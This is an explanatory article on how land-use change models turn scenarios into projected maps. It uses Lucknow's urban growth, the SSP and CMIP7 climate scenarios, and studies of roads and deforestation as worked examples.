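# Forecasting land-use change under multiple scenarios

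## What a land-use projection is and what it is made of

A land-use projection is a map of how people may use land at a future date. A computer program called a land change model produces the map from stated assumptions about population, markets and policy. A study usually contains several maps, one for each set of assumptions. They may cover a single city ten years ahead or the whole globe at the end of the century. The US National Research Council's *Advancing Land Change Modeling* (2014) estimates that thousands of land change models probably exist.

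### Land use, land cover and the gridded map

Land use is what people do with a piece of land, such as farming it, living on it or keeping it as a park. Land cover is what physically lies on it, such as crops, trees, water or concrete. One cover can serve several uses. The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives the example of woodland, which people may use for grazing, timber, walking or conservation. Satellites record cover, so most models take maps of cover as evidence of use.

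A land-use map is usually a grid of square cells, each labelled with the category that fills most of it. This works when cells are small. Larger cells can instead hold shares, for instance 30% cultivated land, 40% grassland and 30% forest. *Modeling the Spatial Dynamics of Regional Land Use* (Verburg, Soepboer and colleagues, 2002), which introduced the regional model CLUE-S, explains that the team's earlier national models used shares because their cells were 7 to 32 kilometres wide, and a single label per cell would have distorted the total area of each land use. Some models do not use a grid. The Chicago model in *A Co-Simulation Platform Coupling Land Use, Transportation, and Building Energy* (2026) divides the region into 143,999 census blocks and simulates where households and jobs settle among them.

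For example, Phapale and Sharma (2026), in *Attention U-Net Cellular Automata for Multi-Class Land Use and Land Cover Change*, used a series of gridded maps to study 1,223 square kilometres of Lucknow, the capital of Uttar Pradesh in northern India, and its fringe. The maps, for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020, came from a global land-cover series based on Landsat satellite images. Phapale and Sharma converted them to cells of about 49 by 54 metres, 464,441 of which fall inside the study area. They also merged the finer classes of the series into four categories, counting bare and fallow land as agriculture and wetlands as water.

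Share of the Lucknow study area in each category, in per cent, from Phapale and Sharma:

| Category | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Vegetation | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 2.95 |
| Built-up | 8.68 | 12.46 | 21.95 | 26.45 |
| Agriculture | 87.63 | 84.06 | 74.61 | 70.33 |

Built-up land tripled in thirty years, from 106 to 324 square kilometres (from 8.7% to 26.5% of the area), while the population roughly doubled, from about 2.4 million to 4.9 million.

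A European Space Agency map for 2021 puts 36.0% of the study area under trees, shrubs or grass, while the 2020 map puts 3.0% under vegetation. Phapale and Sharma attribute most of the gap to trees around villages and in orchards, and to grass on fallow fields, all of which their series labels as cropland. The two maps could both be right about orchards, because an orchard is farmland by use but its land cover is trees.

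The disagreement over built-up land matters more for a projection, because two data series show opposite trends in Lucknow's growth and a forecaster could extend either one. In the study's own maps, built-up land grew from 152 square kilometres in 2000 to 268 in 2010 and 324 in 2020, so growth slowed from 116 square kilometres in the 2000s to 56 in the 2010s. The European Commission's Global Human Settlement Layer shows 133, 181 and 255 square kilometres for the same years, so growth sped up from 48 to 74. Phapale and Sharma suspect that their maps include roads and mixed land at the fringe that fall below the threshold they set for the other series.

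### Transitions and persistence

When a cell changes category between two dates, modellers speak of a transition; when it keeps its category, of persistence. To measure both, they lay one map over the other and count. If n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of cells that went from category i to category j, the transition rate is

P<sub>ij</sub> = n<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> n<sub>ik</sub>

which is the share of all cells starting in i that ended in j. Between 2010 and 2020, 92.1% of Lucknow's farm cells persisted, 6.7% became built-up and 1.2% turned to vegetation. Over the whole study area only 8.1% of cells changed at all, although this was a fast-growing city.

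Net totals can leave out some of the changes between categories. Built-up land grew by 20,933 cells in that decade, but 25,077 cells became built-up and about 4,100 stopped being built-up. Cities seldom turn back into fields, and Phapale and Sharma think such reversals are more likely to be errors in the maps than real change.

### Projection, forecast, scenario, extrapolation

A projection states what will happen if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast states what its author expects to happen. Hsing illustrates projection with a population example in *The Making of the Future*, an essay on forecasting in planning. One can calculate that California will have 35 million people in 2000 if current rates of birth, death and migration continue, without believing that they will. A forecast may use the same arithmetic, but the forecaster also asserts that the assumptions will hold.

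Rayer (2008) notes in *Population Forecast Errors* that, by demographers' convention, a projection is always correct unless it contains a calculation mistake. Later events therefore can't refute a projection, but it also tells readers little about the future until someone has judged how likely its assumptions are. Usage varies, and the National Research Council uses "projection" for any description of a future land system and the pathway to it, and "forecast" for the projection that its makers consider most likely.

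A scenario is the coherent set of assumptions from which a modeller computes a projection. A storyline describes that scenario in words, before anyone has put numbers to it. Exploratory scenarios start from known processes or trends and follow them into the future. Normative scenarios start from an outcome that people want to reach or avoid, and describe what would lead to it. Most sets of scenarios include a baseline for comparison.

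Extrapolation is a method in which the modeller measures a past rate or rule and carries it forward. The main assumption of the resulting projection is stationarity, meaning that the processes of the past period continue unchanged. The modeller still has to choose which past period to measure. Lucknow lost 4.3% of its farmland to building in the 1990s, 11.3% in the 2000s and 6.7% in the 2010s. Applied to the farmland left in 2020, those rates would mean losing about 37, 97 or 58 square kilometres by 2030.

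### A hard case: Lucknow in 2030

Phapale and Sharma also computed a map of Lucknow for 2030. They trained a neural network, a program that learns rules of change from examples, on all three observed decades and then ran it forward from 2020. Built-up land rises to between 32.2% and 35.7% of the study area in the 2030 map. They call this "a continuation of past transitions, not a forecast", because no 2030 map exists to check it against.

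That reason is weak, because nobody can check a forecast when it is made. A better reason is in their list of limitations. The 2030 map assumes that the transitions of 1990–2020 continue, and they never say that this will happen. By the definitions above, the map is a projection, made by extrapolation under a single scenario with no storyline.

The projection continues the past as the network learned it, which does not exactly match the past as observed. Built-up land grew by 20.5% in the last observed decade and grows by 21.7% to 35.0% in the projection. In the 2010s, 89.3% of new built-up cells lay within 200 metres of land that was already built. In the projection, 98.5% to 99.5% do, because the model does not create settlements farther out.

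A planner could still understandably read the map as a forecast. Phapale and Sharma begin by saying that planning for Lucknow's growth needs forecasts of where the city will expand, but they then supply only one scenario. The official plan on the Lucknow Development Authority's *Master Plan Map* page, Master Plan 2031, has almost the same date. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz described the general habit in 1972, in a line that Rayer quotes: "a demographer makes a projection, and his reader uses it as a forecast." Hsing adds that planners need forecasts but usually use projections, because projections follow clearer standards and are easier to update.

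The distinction matters here because the condition may not hold. In November 2026 the state's chief minister, Yogi Adityanath, ordered a proposal to bring the whole of Lucknow district under the development authority, as the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *यूपी* (2026). Anyone building in the district would then need plans approved by the authority, according to a second Amar Ujala report, *लखनऊ* (2026). The transitions of 1990–2020 took place without that extension. If the extension slows building at the fringe, the 2030 map will be wrong as a forecast but still sound as a projection.

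Readers of a forecast can also change the outcome. Hsing points out that a forecast of growth attracts firms, residents and public works, which help bring about that growth, while a forecast of decline may prompt planners to prevent it.

### How much land changes, and where

Every land-use projection estimates how much land changes category and which cells change. The amount and location of change may have different causes. According to Verburg and colleagues, the number of incoming migrants affects how much forest people clear, while soil quality affects where they farm. Some causes, such as population pressure, affect both.

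Many models answer the questions separately, in a chain of steps that CLUE-S shows clearly:

1. The user chooses a scenario.
2. A first module turns the scenario into demand, the total area that each land use must cover in each year. It works with totals for the whole region and has no map in it. The method may be anything from a simple trend to a full economic model.
3. A statistical analysis relates the present pattern of land use to drivers, which are measured variables such as soil type or distance to a road. From this the model computes suitability, a score for how likely each cell is to take each land use.
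4. Allocation assigns the demanded area to particular cells. Land uses compete for the same cell, and the user can add rules, for example that nothing may change inside a nature reserve.
5. The output is a map for that year, and the model goes on to the next.

With this division, a user can raise housing demand without changing the suitability map, or close a reserve to building without changing demand.

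The Lucknow network has no separate demand step. It takes in a window of 32 by 32 cells and four drivers: elevation, distance to major roads, distance to the central business district and population density. For each cell, it computes the probability of each category and assigns the most probable one. The total built-up area is the sum of the cells assigned to that category. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point projected growth of between about 70 and 113 square kilometres by 2030. To see a future with half the growth, a user would have to alter an input such as the population map, because there is no demand figure to change.

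Every model needs calibration, in which the modeller sets its parameters so that it reproduces observed past change. Validation compares the model's output with observations not used in calibration. Phapale and Sharma calibrated their model on 1990–2010 and validated it on 2010–2020. They then retrained the network on all three decades to produce the 2030 map, so the retrained model has not itself been validated.

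### Who uses projections, and what they need

Planners need local detail, a date within the life of a plan and a figure they can act on, but their purposes vary. In *Land-Use Modelling in Planning Practice*, Koomen and Borsboom-van Beurden describe a Dutch model that has been used to extend trends, compare scenarios and search for the best arrangement of land. A map of the best arrangement is of little use for predicting what will happen. In the United States, the Chesapeake Bay Program, a partnership of federal agencies, states and Washington, D.C., feeds land-use scenarios into a model of the bay's watershed. According to the National Research Council, that model computes how much nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment would reach the water. An error in the land-use map therefore carries over into the pollution estimate.

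Climate modellers need land-use projections that cover the whole globe, often to 2100, and are consistent with a scenario's emissions. They account for land cover partly because it changes how much sunlight the ground reflects, and the IPCC's definition of an emissions scenario includes human changes to land cover. The exact site of a new suburb matters much less to them than to a planner.

Ecologists studying the future of species need futures that differ enough to be worth comparing, and land categories that matter to animals and plants. A Lucknow map that puts forest, shrubland and grassland into one class would be of little use to them. Albert, Hervé and colleagues (2020), in *What ecologists should know before using land use/cover change projections*, reviewed 166 papers and found more than 200 different storylines. But most of the studies relied on a single land-use model, and few explained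 their choice of date, resolution or storylines. Differences between the futures in a single-model study may therefore reflect its storylines, but the study cannot show how much another model would have changed the results.

Carbon markets need a baseline, which *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*, an IPCC special report, defines as the reference scenario against which to measure a change in emissions or removals. For a project that protects a forest, the baseline is the clearing that would have happened without the project, which no one can observe. The National Research Council concluded that such policies need models based more firmly on the processes behind land change, not only on patterns in past maps.

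## How a scenario becomes an amount of land

Global modellers compute demand, the total area of each land use, from population, diets and crop yields. Many city studies extrapolate past rates of change instead. The appropriate method depends partly on the kind of scenario.

### Trends, explorations and goals

A modeller can extend a current trend, explore what happens if some of its causes change, or work back from a goal, as in the normative scenarios described earlier.

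*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven scenarios that cover all of these approaches. CMIP7 is the seventh phase of a project in which climate-modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. The Medium scenario continues the policies in force in 2025. In High, governments roll back climate policy, countries cooperate less and interest in fossil fuels grows. Very Low is designed to keep peak warming as low as is still plausible and bring warming back below 1.5°C by 2100. The modellers then had to find the emission cuts, diets and uses of land that would achieve this.

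Modelers who extend current trends must decide which policies to include and what to hold constant. For the Medium scenario, Van Vuuren and colleagues count only policies that governments are officially implementing, not pledges without policies behind them. They hold those policies constant but let technology develop. The same policy can have different results in a later decade. For example, a country that keeps its forest law unchanged may still lose forest faster if the price of beef rises.

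A scenario can also be of more than one kind. High has an exploratory storyline, but its designers also aimed for an end point, emissions "as high as plausible". Some European land-use scenarios for 2050 start from reasons for valuing nature, whether for its own sake, for its benefits to society or as part of culture. *Predicted decline in common bird and butterfly species despite conservation policy scenarios* (2025) used three of these alongside a more conventional sustainability scenario. Their land areas describe what each vision would require and are not evidence that Europe is moving towards it.

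### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

The most widely used global storylines are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how societies might develop over this century. *Land-use futures in the shared socio-economic pathways* (Popp, Calvin and colleagues, 2016) projects the areas of cropland, pasture and forest under each one.

Each storyline first becomes a set of verbal settings. In SSP1 (sustainability), governments regulate land strictly, yields rise fast and people eat little meat. In SSP3 (regional rivalry), governments hardly regulate land, new farming technology spreads slowly and countries trade little food. The modelling teams then turned these settings into numbers. They all used the same figures for population and economic growth, but each team chose its own numbers for the rest, such as what "rapid" growth in yields means. Popp and colleagues left these choices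 open to see how much the interpretation mattered. The teams' different choices are one reason datasets of future cropland and pasture differ even for the same pathway and climate target, as Malbranque, Hu and Cherubini found in *Comparing trends of crop and pasture in future land-use scenarios* (2024).

The numbers go into an integrated assessment model, a program that links the economy, energy, land and emissions. The demand for food is population multiplied by consumption per person, which depends on income, tastes and prices. The model meets this demand with higher yields, more farmland or imports, within the storyline's limits on clearing forest and on trade. It returns the area of each land use for each region and period. Popp and colleagues used five such models and picked one model's result to represent each pathway.

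Changes in world demand and farmland between 2005 and 2100 without climate policy, from Popp and colleagues (percentages calculated from their tonnages):

| Pathway | Crop demand | Livestock demand | Farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | +53% | +34% | Falls by 810 million hectares |
| SSP2, middle of the road | +76% | +94% | Cropland +231 million hectares, pasture +204 million |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | +117% | +102% | Rises by 1,080 million hectares |
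| SSP4, inequality | +59% | +59% | Cropland rises slightly, pasture strongly |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | +77% | +142% in 2070 | Cropland rises to 2050, then falls; pasture falls |

For scale, the world had about 4,900 million hectares of farmland in 2005, of which 1,500 million were cropland.

A rough calculation for SSP2 shows how demand and yields determine the amount of cropland. The world grew 3,750 million tonnes of crops in 2005, by dry weight. Demand in 2100 is 2,860 million tonnes higher, so farmers must grow 1.76 times as much. Yields rise by a factor of 1.6. Dividing 1.76 by 1.6 gives 1.10 times as much cropland, or about 150 million extra hectares. The model's figure is 231 million. Part of the gap probably comes from where the crops grow, since SSP2 adds farmland mainly in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. If yields did not rise, meeting the same demand would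 take more than 1,100 million extra hectares.

The amount of farmland in a scenario therefore depends heavily on the yields it assumes. In SSP1, crop demand is 50% higher than in 2005, yet farmland shrinks. SSP2 and SSP5 have almost the same crop demand in 2100 but different amounts of farmland. In SSP4, yields improve in every region, but the world average falls after 2050 because a growing share of production comes from low-yield regions. In *Key determinants of global land-use projections*, Stehfest, van Zeist and colleagues (2019) varied six drivers separately and in combination. They found that population and agricultural efficiency most influenced the area of cropland and pasture.

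Adding a climate target changes the totals again. Under the strictest target that Popp and colleagues modelled, energy crops cover 270 million hectares by 2100 in SSP1 and 1,517 million in SSP4, which is about the area of the world's cropland in 2005. The target could not be met in SSP3.

### What the 2026 climate scenarios use for land

The seven CMIP7 scenarios still use these pathways, with newer numbers. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) lists the model and pathway behind each one. Four, including Medium, use SSP2. Very Low uses SSP1, High uses SSP3, and a scenario that follows High until mid-century and then cuts emissions steeply uses SSP5.

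The updated SSP2 has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than the original. More people need more food, so SSP2 may need more farmland under the newer assumptions than Popp and colleagues projected. But income per person in 2100 is 10% to 25% lower in most of the updated pathways than in the originals, and poorer people generally eat less meat, which would reduce the need for pasture.

The choice of pathway for High matters more to people who study land than to climate modellers. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that versions built on SSP3 and SSP5 gave fairly similar emissions. They preferred SSP3 because its societies would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more useful for studying the effects of climate change. But the two pathways differ greatly in land use. In Popp and colleagues' results, farmland grows by 1,080 million hectares in SSP3, while pasture shrinks throughout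 the century in SSP5. The highest scenario of the previous round used SSP5, so an ecologist who replaces it with High changes the assumptions about farming as well as the amount of warming.

The modellers also left out the effects of climate change on farming. Crops in High grow as if the climate had stayed the same, although Hausfather estimates 3.3°C of warming by 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues did this because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate climate damage, and would count that damage twice if the scenarios already included it. The cropland area in High is therefore not an estimate of the area farmers would need with that much warming.

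Climate models can't use national or regional totals directly, so a team at the University of Maryland converts the totals into maps. The team also adjusts each land-use model's output so that it joins the historical record without a jump. Maps from earlier rounds had as few as four land-use types. The new ones have 13, including five groups of crops, two kinds of grazing land, urban land and forest plantations (Chini, Hurtt and colleagues, *Next-Generation Harmonized Land-Use Forcing Datasets for Global Carbon and Climate Models*, 2026). Each map cell is a quarter of a degree wide, about 28 kilometres at the equator, and records the share of its area under each type.

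input4MIPs' *Land use*, the guide for climate modellers who use these maps, lists files for every scenario except Low. It also reports an error in the file for High. In some small countries cropland grew so fast that the program placed wood harvest on cells without forest for the first few years. The organisers expected very little long-term effect on the climate and did not correct the file. The error shows that a total can look acceptable for a country and still not fit on its map.

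The IAM Consortium, the association of integrated assessment modellers, now also checks the near-term totals. A scenario fails its *Land cover* criterion if land cover in 2030 differs by more than 10% from reference values based on the Maryland data. The check identifies models with an unrealistic start, but it can't test the totals for 2100.

### Trend lines and fixed targets

City studies rarely have a model of food markets to draw on, and crop yields do not determine how much housing is built. The simplest substitute is a trend line. Suppose someone in 2010 had used the areas Phapale and Sharma measured to project Lucknow's built-up land for 2020. The city had 101,929 built-up cells in 2010. Adding as many cells as the city gained in the 1990s gives 119,512, and adding as many as it gained in the 2000s gives 145,966. Applying the 1990s percentage growth instead gives about 146,400, and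 applying that of the 2000s gives about 179,500. The maps for 2020 show 122,862 built-up cells.

The shape of the trend line matters as well as the period it is based on. A constant percentage growth rate makes sense if the city's size drives its growth, for instance because new suburbs attract more firms and residents. But that rate can't continue for long in a fixed study area, because the farmland runs out.

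Whether a straight-line projection is too high or too low also depends on the maps used. Extending the trend of the 2000s to 2020 overestimates the area on Phapale and Sharma's maps. On the Global Human Settlement Layer, where growth sped up, the same method projects 229 square kilometres, below the 255 mapped.

A policy target makes the calculation easier still, because the modeller enters the target as the demand. Farmland covered 70.3% of the Lucknow study area in 2020. If a plan required it to cover at least 68% in 2030, farmland in the model could shrink by at most about 10,800 cells, or 28 square kilometres.

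The resulting map will always meet the target, so it isn't evidence that the city can. But the modeller can convert the target back into a rate and compare it with past rates. A loss of 28 square kilometres would be 3.3% of the farmland in ten years. The net loss was 4.1% in the 1990s, 11.2% in the 2000s and 5.7% in the 2010s. The plan would have to slow farmland loss to a lower rate than in any decade on record, and the planners would need to explain how.

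### The Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. In land-use work this means that a cell's chance of becoming built-up depends only on its present category. The modeller takes the transition rates P<sub>ij</sub> from two past maps, as defined in the previous section, and applies them to the latest areas:

a<sub>j</sub>(2020) = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>(2010) × P<sub>ij</sub>

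Here a<sub>i</sub>(2010) is the number of cells in category i in 2010, and a<sub>j</sub>(2020) is the projected number in category j in 2020. The calculation assumes stationarity, which a later section tests.

The table shows this calculation for built-up land in Lucknow, once with 1990s rates and once with 2000s rates. The areas and rates come from Phapale and Sharma.

| Category in 2010 | Cells in 2010 | Rate to built-up, 1990–2000 | Built-up in 2020 | Rate to built-up, 2000–2010 | Built-up in 2020 |
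|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1,366 | 0.6% | 8 | 1.4% | 19 |
| Vegetation | 14,607 | 6.4% | 935 | 5.2% | 760 |
| Built-up | 101,929 | 98.1% | 99,992 | 98.6% | 100,502 |
| Agriculture | 346,539 | 4.3% | 14,901 | 11.3% | 39,159 |
| Total | 464,441 | | about 115,800 | | about 140,400 |

The observed figure, 122,862, lies between the two projections. Their totals are 6% too low and 14% too high, and these percentages are small because most of the cells were already built-up in 2010. Lucknow gained 20,933 built-up cells in the decade. The rates of the 1990s give a gain of about 13,900, a third too low, and the rates of the 2000s give about 38,500, 84% too high.

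A Markov chain improves on a trend line by taking new built-up land from particular categories, so growth slows as farmland runs out and the areas always add up to the whole. But it also carries errors in the maps forward. Both sets of rates include the doubtful reversals mentioned earlier, in which built-up land turns back into fields. Over one decade, these reversals remove only 1,400 to 1,900 cells from the projected city.

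Applying the same rates repeatedly over many decades leads to fixed shares of each category, whatever the starting map. Built-up land settles at about 70% of the study area with the rates of the 1990s and at about 90% with those of the 2000s. Without the reversals, in which built-up land changes back to another category, it would eventually cover the whole area. The calculated long-run size of the city therefore depends on reversals that are probably mapping errors.

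### The past decade as an unstated scenario

The two Markov projections differ by about 24,600 cells, or 65 square kilometres, which is more than the 56 square kilometres Lucknow grew in the whole of the 2010s. In the first projection, growth returns to the slower rate of the 1990s, while in the second the boom continues. A study could have published either one as "business as usual", but that label would have hidden the most important assumption, which is the growth rate. If the study called them "slow growth" and "fast growth", readers would recognise them as scenarios and could ask for reasons.

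Averaging the two sets of rates gives about 128,100 built-up cells, which is closer to the actual number than the rates of the 2000s give but still overestimates growth by 25%. It also assumes that the next decade will be midway between two very different ones, and nothing in the maps supports that assumption over the alternatives.

Modellers still have to make this choice when they use machine learning. Phapale and Sharma trained all their models on both earlier decades, and the models still disagreed widely about how much of the study area would change by 2020. For the neural networks, the amount depended mostly on a training setting. Networks have few examples of rare categories such as water to learn from, so modellers often give errors on those categories more weight. The networks predicted change in 7.5% to 8.6% of the area with this weighting, and in 4.2% to 4.8% without it. A random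 forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, predicted 14.6%. The observed figure was 8.1%. A planner who received only one of these maps couldn't tell that a technical setting had nearly doubled or halved the predicted change.

### "Ecological protection" and "rapid development"

Many city and regional modellers want several scenarios but have no economic model to produce them, so they often multiply transition rates by factors they choose. For example, they might multiply the rate from farmland to built-up land by 0.7 for an "ecological protection" scenario and by 1.3 for "rapid development". They then adjust the share of farmland that stays farmland so that the rates for farmland still add up to 100%.

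The method takes little work, is easy to follow, and lets a reader see what a given reduction would mean, but the factor often has no source. Lucknow's record offers a way to judge its size. The rate of conversion from farmland to built-up land in the 2000s was 2.6 times that of the 1990s, and in the 2010s it fell to 0.6 times that of the 2000s. A factor of 0.7 or 1.3 changes the rate by less than either of those shifts.

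The names of the scenarios can therefore mislead. An "ecological protection" scenario that uses the rates of the 2000s, with the farmland rate multiplied by 0.7, has about 128,700 built-up cells in 2020. A "rapid development" scenario that uses the rates of the 1990s, multiplied by 1.3, has about 120,300. The protected city is larger because the choice of decade has a greater effect than the factor. Within one study, both scenarios would start from the same rates, so rapid development would produce the larger city. But a planner would learn little from the difference between them about the range of possible growth.

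The factors can also create change that no policy in the scenario accounts for. Suppose that protection halves all the 2000s rates at which vegetation turns into something else. Vegetation in Lucknow then grows by 9% in ten years, even without tree planting, because about 3,100 farm cells still turn into vegetation while the opposite flow has halved. Some of this exchange may be misclassification, since the maps label orchards and village trees as cropland. If so, some of the growth credited to conservation comes from mapping errors.

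The recipe also doesn't account for where people go when a scenario reduces building. Multiplying the farmland rate of the 2000s by 0.7 removes about 31 square kilometres of building. The people who would have lived there might live more densely, move outside the study area or never come to Lucknow, and each possibility has different consequences for land. The integrated assessment models do account, at least roughly, for the equivalent problem with food. If a storyline protects forest in one region, the model has to raise yields, import more or reduce consumption.

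A modeller could justify a factor with evidence of a policy's effect. If farmland near a city disappeared 30% more slowly after a new planning law, and no such slowdown occurred in similar places without the law, a factor of 0.7 would be a reasonable starting point. The proposal to bring all of Lucknow district under the development authority might allow such a comparison. The comparison would need care, because governments tend to introduce controls where growth is fastest.

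Another way is to calculate the total from quantities that a storyline can describe, as the global models do. For a city, these could be population and built-up land per person. Phapale and Sharma's figures imply about 44 square metres per person in 1990, 65 in 2010 and 66 in 2020. A projection made in 2010 that assumed 4.9 million people by 2020 and no change in land per person would have given about 320 square kilometres of built-up land, compared with the 324 observed.

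The close match is partly due to hindsight, because nobody in 2010 knew the population of 2020. Land per person had also risen by almost half since 1990, and continuing that rise in a straight line would have given about 370 square kilometres. Still, planners can debate both assumptions. They can compare 66 square metres per person with figures from other cities, or ask how new apartment blocks would change it, but they can do neither with only a factor of 0.7.

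## Drivers of change and maps of suitability

A demand figure doesn't specify which cells will change. To rank the cells, a modeller uses drivers such as slope or distance to a road to map their suitability for each land use.

### A regression, with one cell worked by hand

Many models use logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a yes-or-no statement is true, for example that a cell is a coconut plantation. For cell i the equation is

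ln(P<sub>i</sub> / (1 − P<sub>i</sub>)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1,i</sub> + … + β<sub>n</sub>X<sub>n,i</sub>

P<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the cell has the land use, and each X is the value of one driver there. The βs are coefficients fitted to match the map as closely as possible. The fraction P<sub>i</sub>/(1 − P<sub>i</sub>) is the odds that the cell has the land use.

Verburg and colleagues fitted one such equation for each of four land uses on Sibuyan, a Philippine island of 456 square kilometres with forested mountains in the middle and gentler slopes around them. They began with eleven drivers and dropped those that did not help explain the pattern. They sampled cells some distance apart because neighbouring cells tend to resemble each other and so add little independent evidence.

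Take an invented cell 10 metres above sea level, with a population density of 100 in the study's units. Suppose it lies on level ground where a town, a road and a stream meet the sea, in the baseline classes for rock and erosion. Every other term is then zero, and the equation for coconut gives

0.5773 − 0.0021 × 10 + 0.0009 × 100 = 0.646

The odds are e<sup>0.646</sup>, or 1.91, so the probability is 1.91/2.91, or 66%. The same cell scores 30% for grassland and 14% for rice. These three figures already add up to more than 100% because each land use has a separate equation. They are useful for comparing cells and land uses, but they are not literal chances.

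The coefficients also show how much each driver matters. Each extra metre of elevation multiplies the odds of rice by 0.975, so an extra 100 metres cuts them to about a twelfth. If the invented cell were at 200 metres and nothing else changed, coconut would still score 56%, but rice would score about 0.1%.

These equations describe where each land use is now, which is a good guide to change only if new plantations go on the same sort of land as old ones. Verburg and colleagues warn that their method can't simulate clearing in a pristine forest, because there is no existing pattern of farming to learn from.

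### Random forests and neural networks

A modeller with maps from two dates can learn from the cells that changed. Liang, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the drivers of sustainable land expansion using a patch-generating land use*, did this for Wuhan, China, with a model called PLUS. For each land use, they labelled a sampled cell 1 if it changed to that use, whatever it was before, and 0 otherwise. This takes one analysis per land use, whereas analysing every transition separately would take 12 for Lucknow's four categories and 90 for a map with ten.

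PLUS then trains a random forest on the labelled cells. Each decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the drivers, such as whether a road lies within 500 metres, and ends in a vote for or against change. A cell's score is the share of trees that vote for change, so 70 votes out of 100 give a score of 0.7.

Decision trees can capture patterns that the Sibuyan equations can't. Grassland on the island forms a belt between the coconut plantations below and the forest above. A tree can set both a lower and an upper elevation limit for grassland, while an equation with a single coefficient for elevation can only make grassland steadily more likely or steadily less likely uphill. This may be one reason why grassland had the poorest fit of the four land uses. A regression can also represent the belt, but only if the modeller thinks to add a curved term for elevation.

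Neural networks can also learn which features of the surroundings matter. Phapale and Sharma summarised the neighbourhood for their random forest as the mix of categories in a block of three by three cells, about 150 metres across. Their network instead takes in the full arrangement of categories in a window about 1.6 kilometres across. The disadvantage is that none of the network's 8.7 million parameters has a plain meaning, such as the effect of a metre of elevation on rice.

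In Lucknow, the extra flexibility improved the predictions only a little. The best network scored 22.0% on the figure of merit, a measure of correctly placed change, and the random forest scored 20.3%. That network's score varied across repeated training runs by almost as much as this 1.7-point difference.

### Predictor, driver and cause

The word "driver" suggests something that pushes land from one use to another, but a model can use a variable without any evidence that it does so. It helps to separate three ideas:

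- A predictor is any variable that helps to guess where land will change, for whatever reason.
- A driver is a variable that a modeller includes because some theory links it to land use. Verburg and colleagues admit only such variables, to avoid chance correlations. Many are stand-ins, as when distance to a town represents the cost of taking crops to market.
- A cause is something that would alter land use if someone changed it and left everything else alone.

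A good predictor of land-use change is enough for a forecast in which nobody intervenes, but to estimate what would change if a government built a highway or closed a forest, the modeller needs to know what causes land-use change.

A variable can correlate strongly with deforestation without being shown to cause it. In a 2014 review of tropical rainforest models, Rosa, Ahmed and Ewers cite two analyses of the Amazon. One found that gross national product accounted for 71% of the year-to-year variation in deforestation. In the other, a different team examined the timing and found no statistical evidence that any economic variable had systematically caused the variation.

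### What roads do to forests

That review covered 48 models of the Amazon, the Congo basin and South-East Asia. The models had about ten inputs on average, and one had 47. Roads were the most common input, used in 34 models. Landscape factors such as altitude and slope were used in 30, and soil in 25. Only 15 models used economic inputs such as farm prices, mostly to estimate how much forest would be lost rather than where.

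The list has changed little since. Honnef and Pontius (2025), in *Best Practices for Applying and Interpreting the Total Operating Characteristic*, found that newer studies used elevation, slope, soil, climate, protected areas, population, and distances to transport, city centres and other land covers. The number of inputs still varies widely, from four in Phapale and Sharma's Lucknow model to 44 candidates in a tropical study described below.

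A driver's importance also depends on the place. Rosa and colleagues cite a study of seven Amazonian regions in which altitude was an important predictor of clearing in Ecuador, at the edge of the Andes, but not in the six flatter regions. Modellers therefore can't safely use coefficients estimated elsewhere.

Strong evidence shows that roads predict forest clearing. *Ghost roads and the destruction of Asia-Pacific tropical forests* (2024) used road maps that volunteers spent about 7,000 hours making from images. These maps contain three to six times as many roads as the leading global datasets. Of 38 variables, road density had by far the strongest correlation with deforestation, and road building almost always came before local forest loss.

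That order of events fits a causal effect but doesn't prove one. A company that plans to clear a forest for oil palm will usually build the road before it fells the trees. The plan to clear would then be the reason for the road, and blocking one route might only move the road elsewhere.

Engert, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Road expansion risk predicts future hotspots of tropical deforestation*, show that the location of roads is predictable. They trained a random forest on 137 million one-hectare cells and kept 20 of 44 candidate variables. Distance to a river, population density and slope mattered most. They then used the physical variables to score how well land suits road building. That score and four others, without any road map, predicted forest loss about as well as models that include detailed road data.

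Flat, dry ground suits both roads and farms, so part of what a road map contributes to a model could come from the land itself. But the strongest of the five variables was the administrative region, which the team had coded by ranking regions on how much road building or forest damage they already had. The model therefore succeeds partly by repeating information about past damage. Engert and colleagues also point out that a new road lets settlers in, and once enough people live there, they need more roads.

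To isolate a road's effect on forest, researchers need roads whose placement had nothing to do with the forest. Asher, Garg and Novosad (2020), in *The Ecological Impact of Transportation Infrastructure*, found such roads in an Indian programme that built roads to more than 100,000 villages. Officials gave priority to villages above a population threshold, usually 500 or 1,000 people. Villages just above and just below the threshold should be alike in other respects, but those above it were 16 percentage points more likely to get a road.

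Asher and colleagues found no difference in forest cover between the villages in their first comparison. A second comparison, between villages that got their roads earlier and later, found that forest cover fell by about 0.5% during construction and later recovered. It ruled out a lasting loss of more than 0.2%. Yet villages with a paved road in 2001 had much less forest than villages without one, and that gap shrank towards zero as the researchers accounted for other differences between them. A model trained on the raw pattern would have associated village roads with less forest, and might have predicted losses from the road programme that did not occur.

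Highways had a very different effect. Asher and colleagues estimate that upgrading the route between India's four largest cities cut forest cover by 20% in a 100-kilometre band around it. Employment in logging and wood-processing firms rose along the route, which suggests that demand for timber caused the loss. The evidence is weaker than for village roads because there were only two highway networks to compare. But forest along the second network held steady until construction there sped up in 2008, which supports the estimate.

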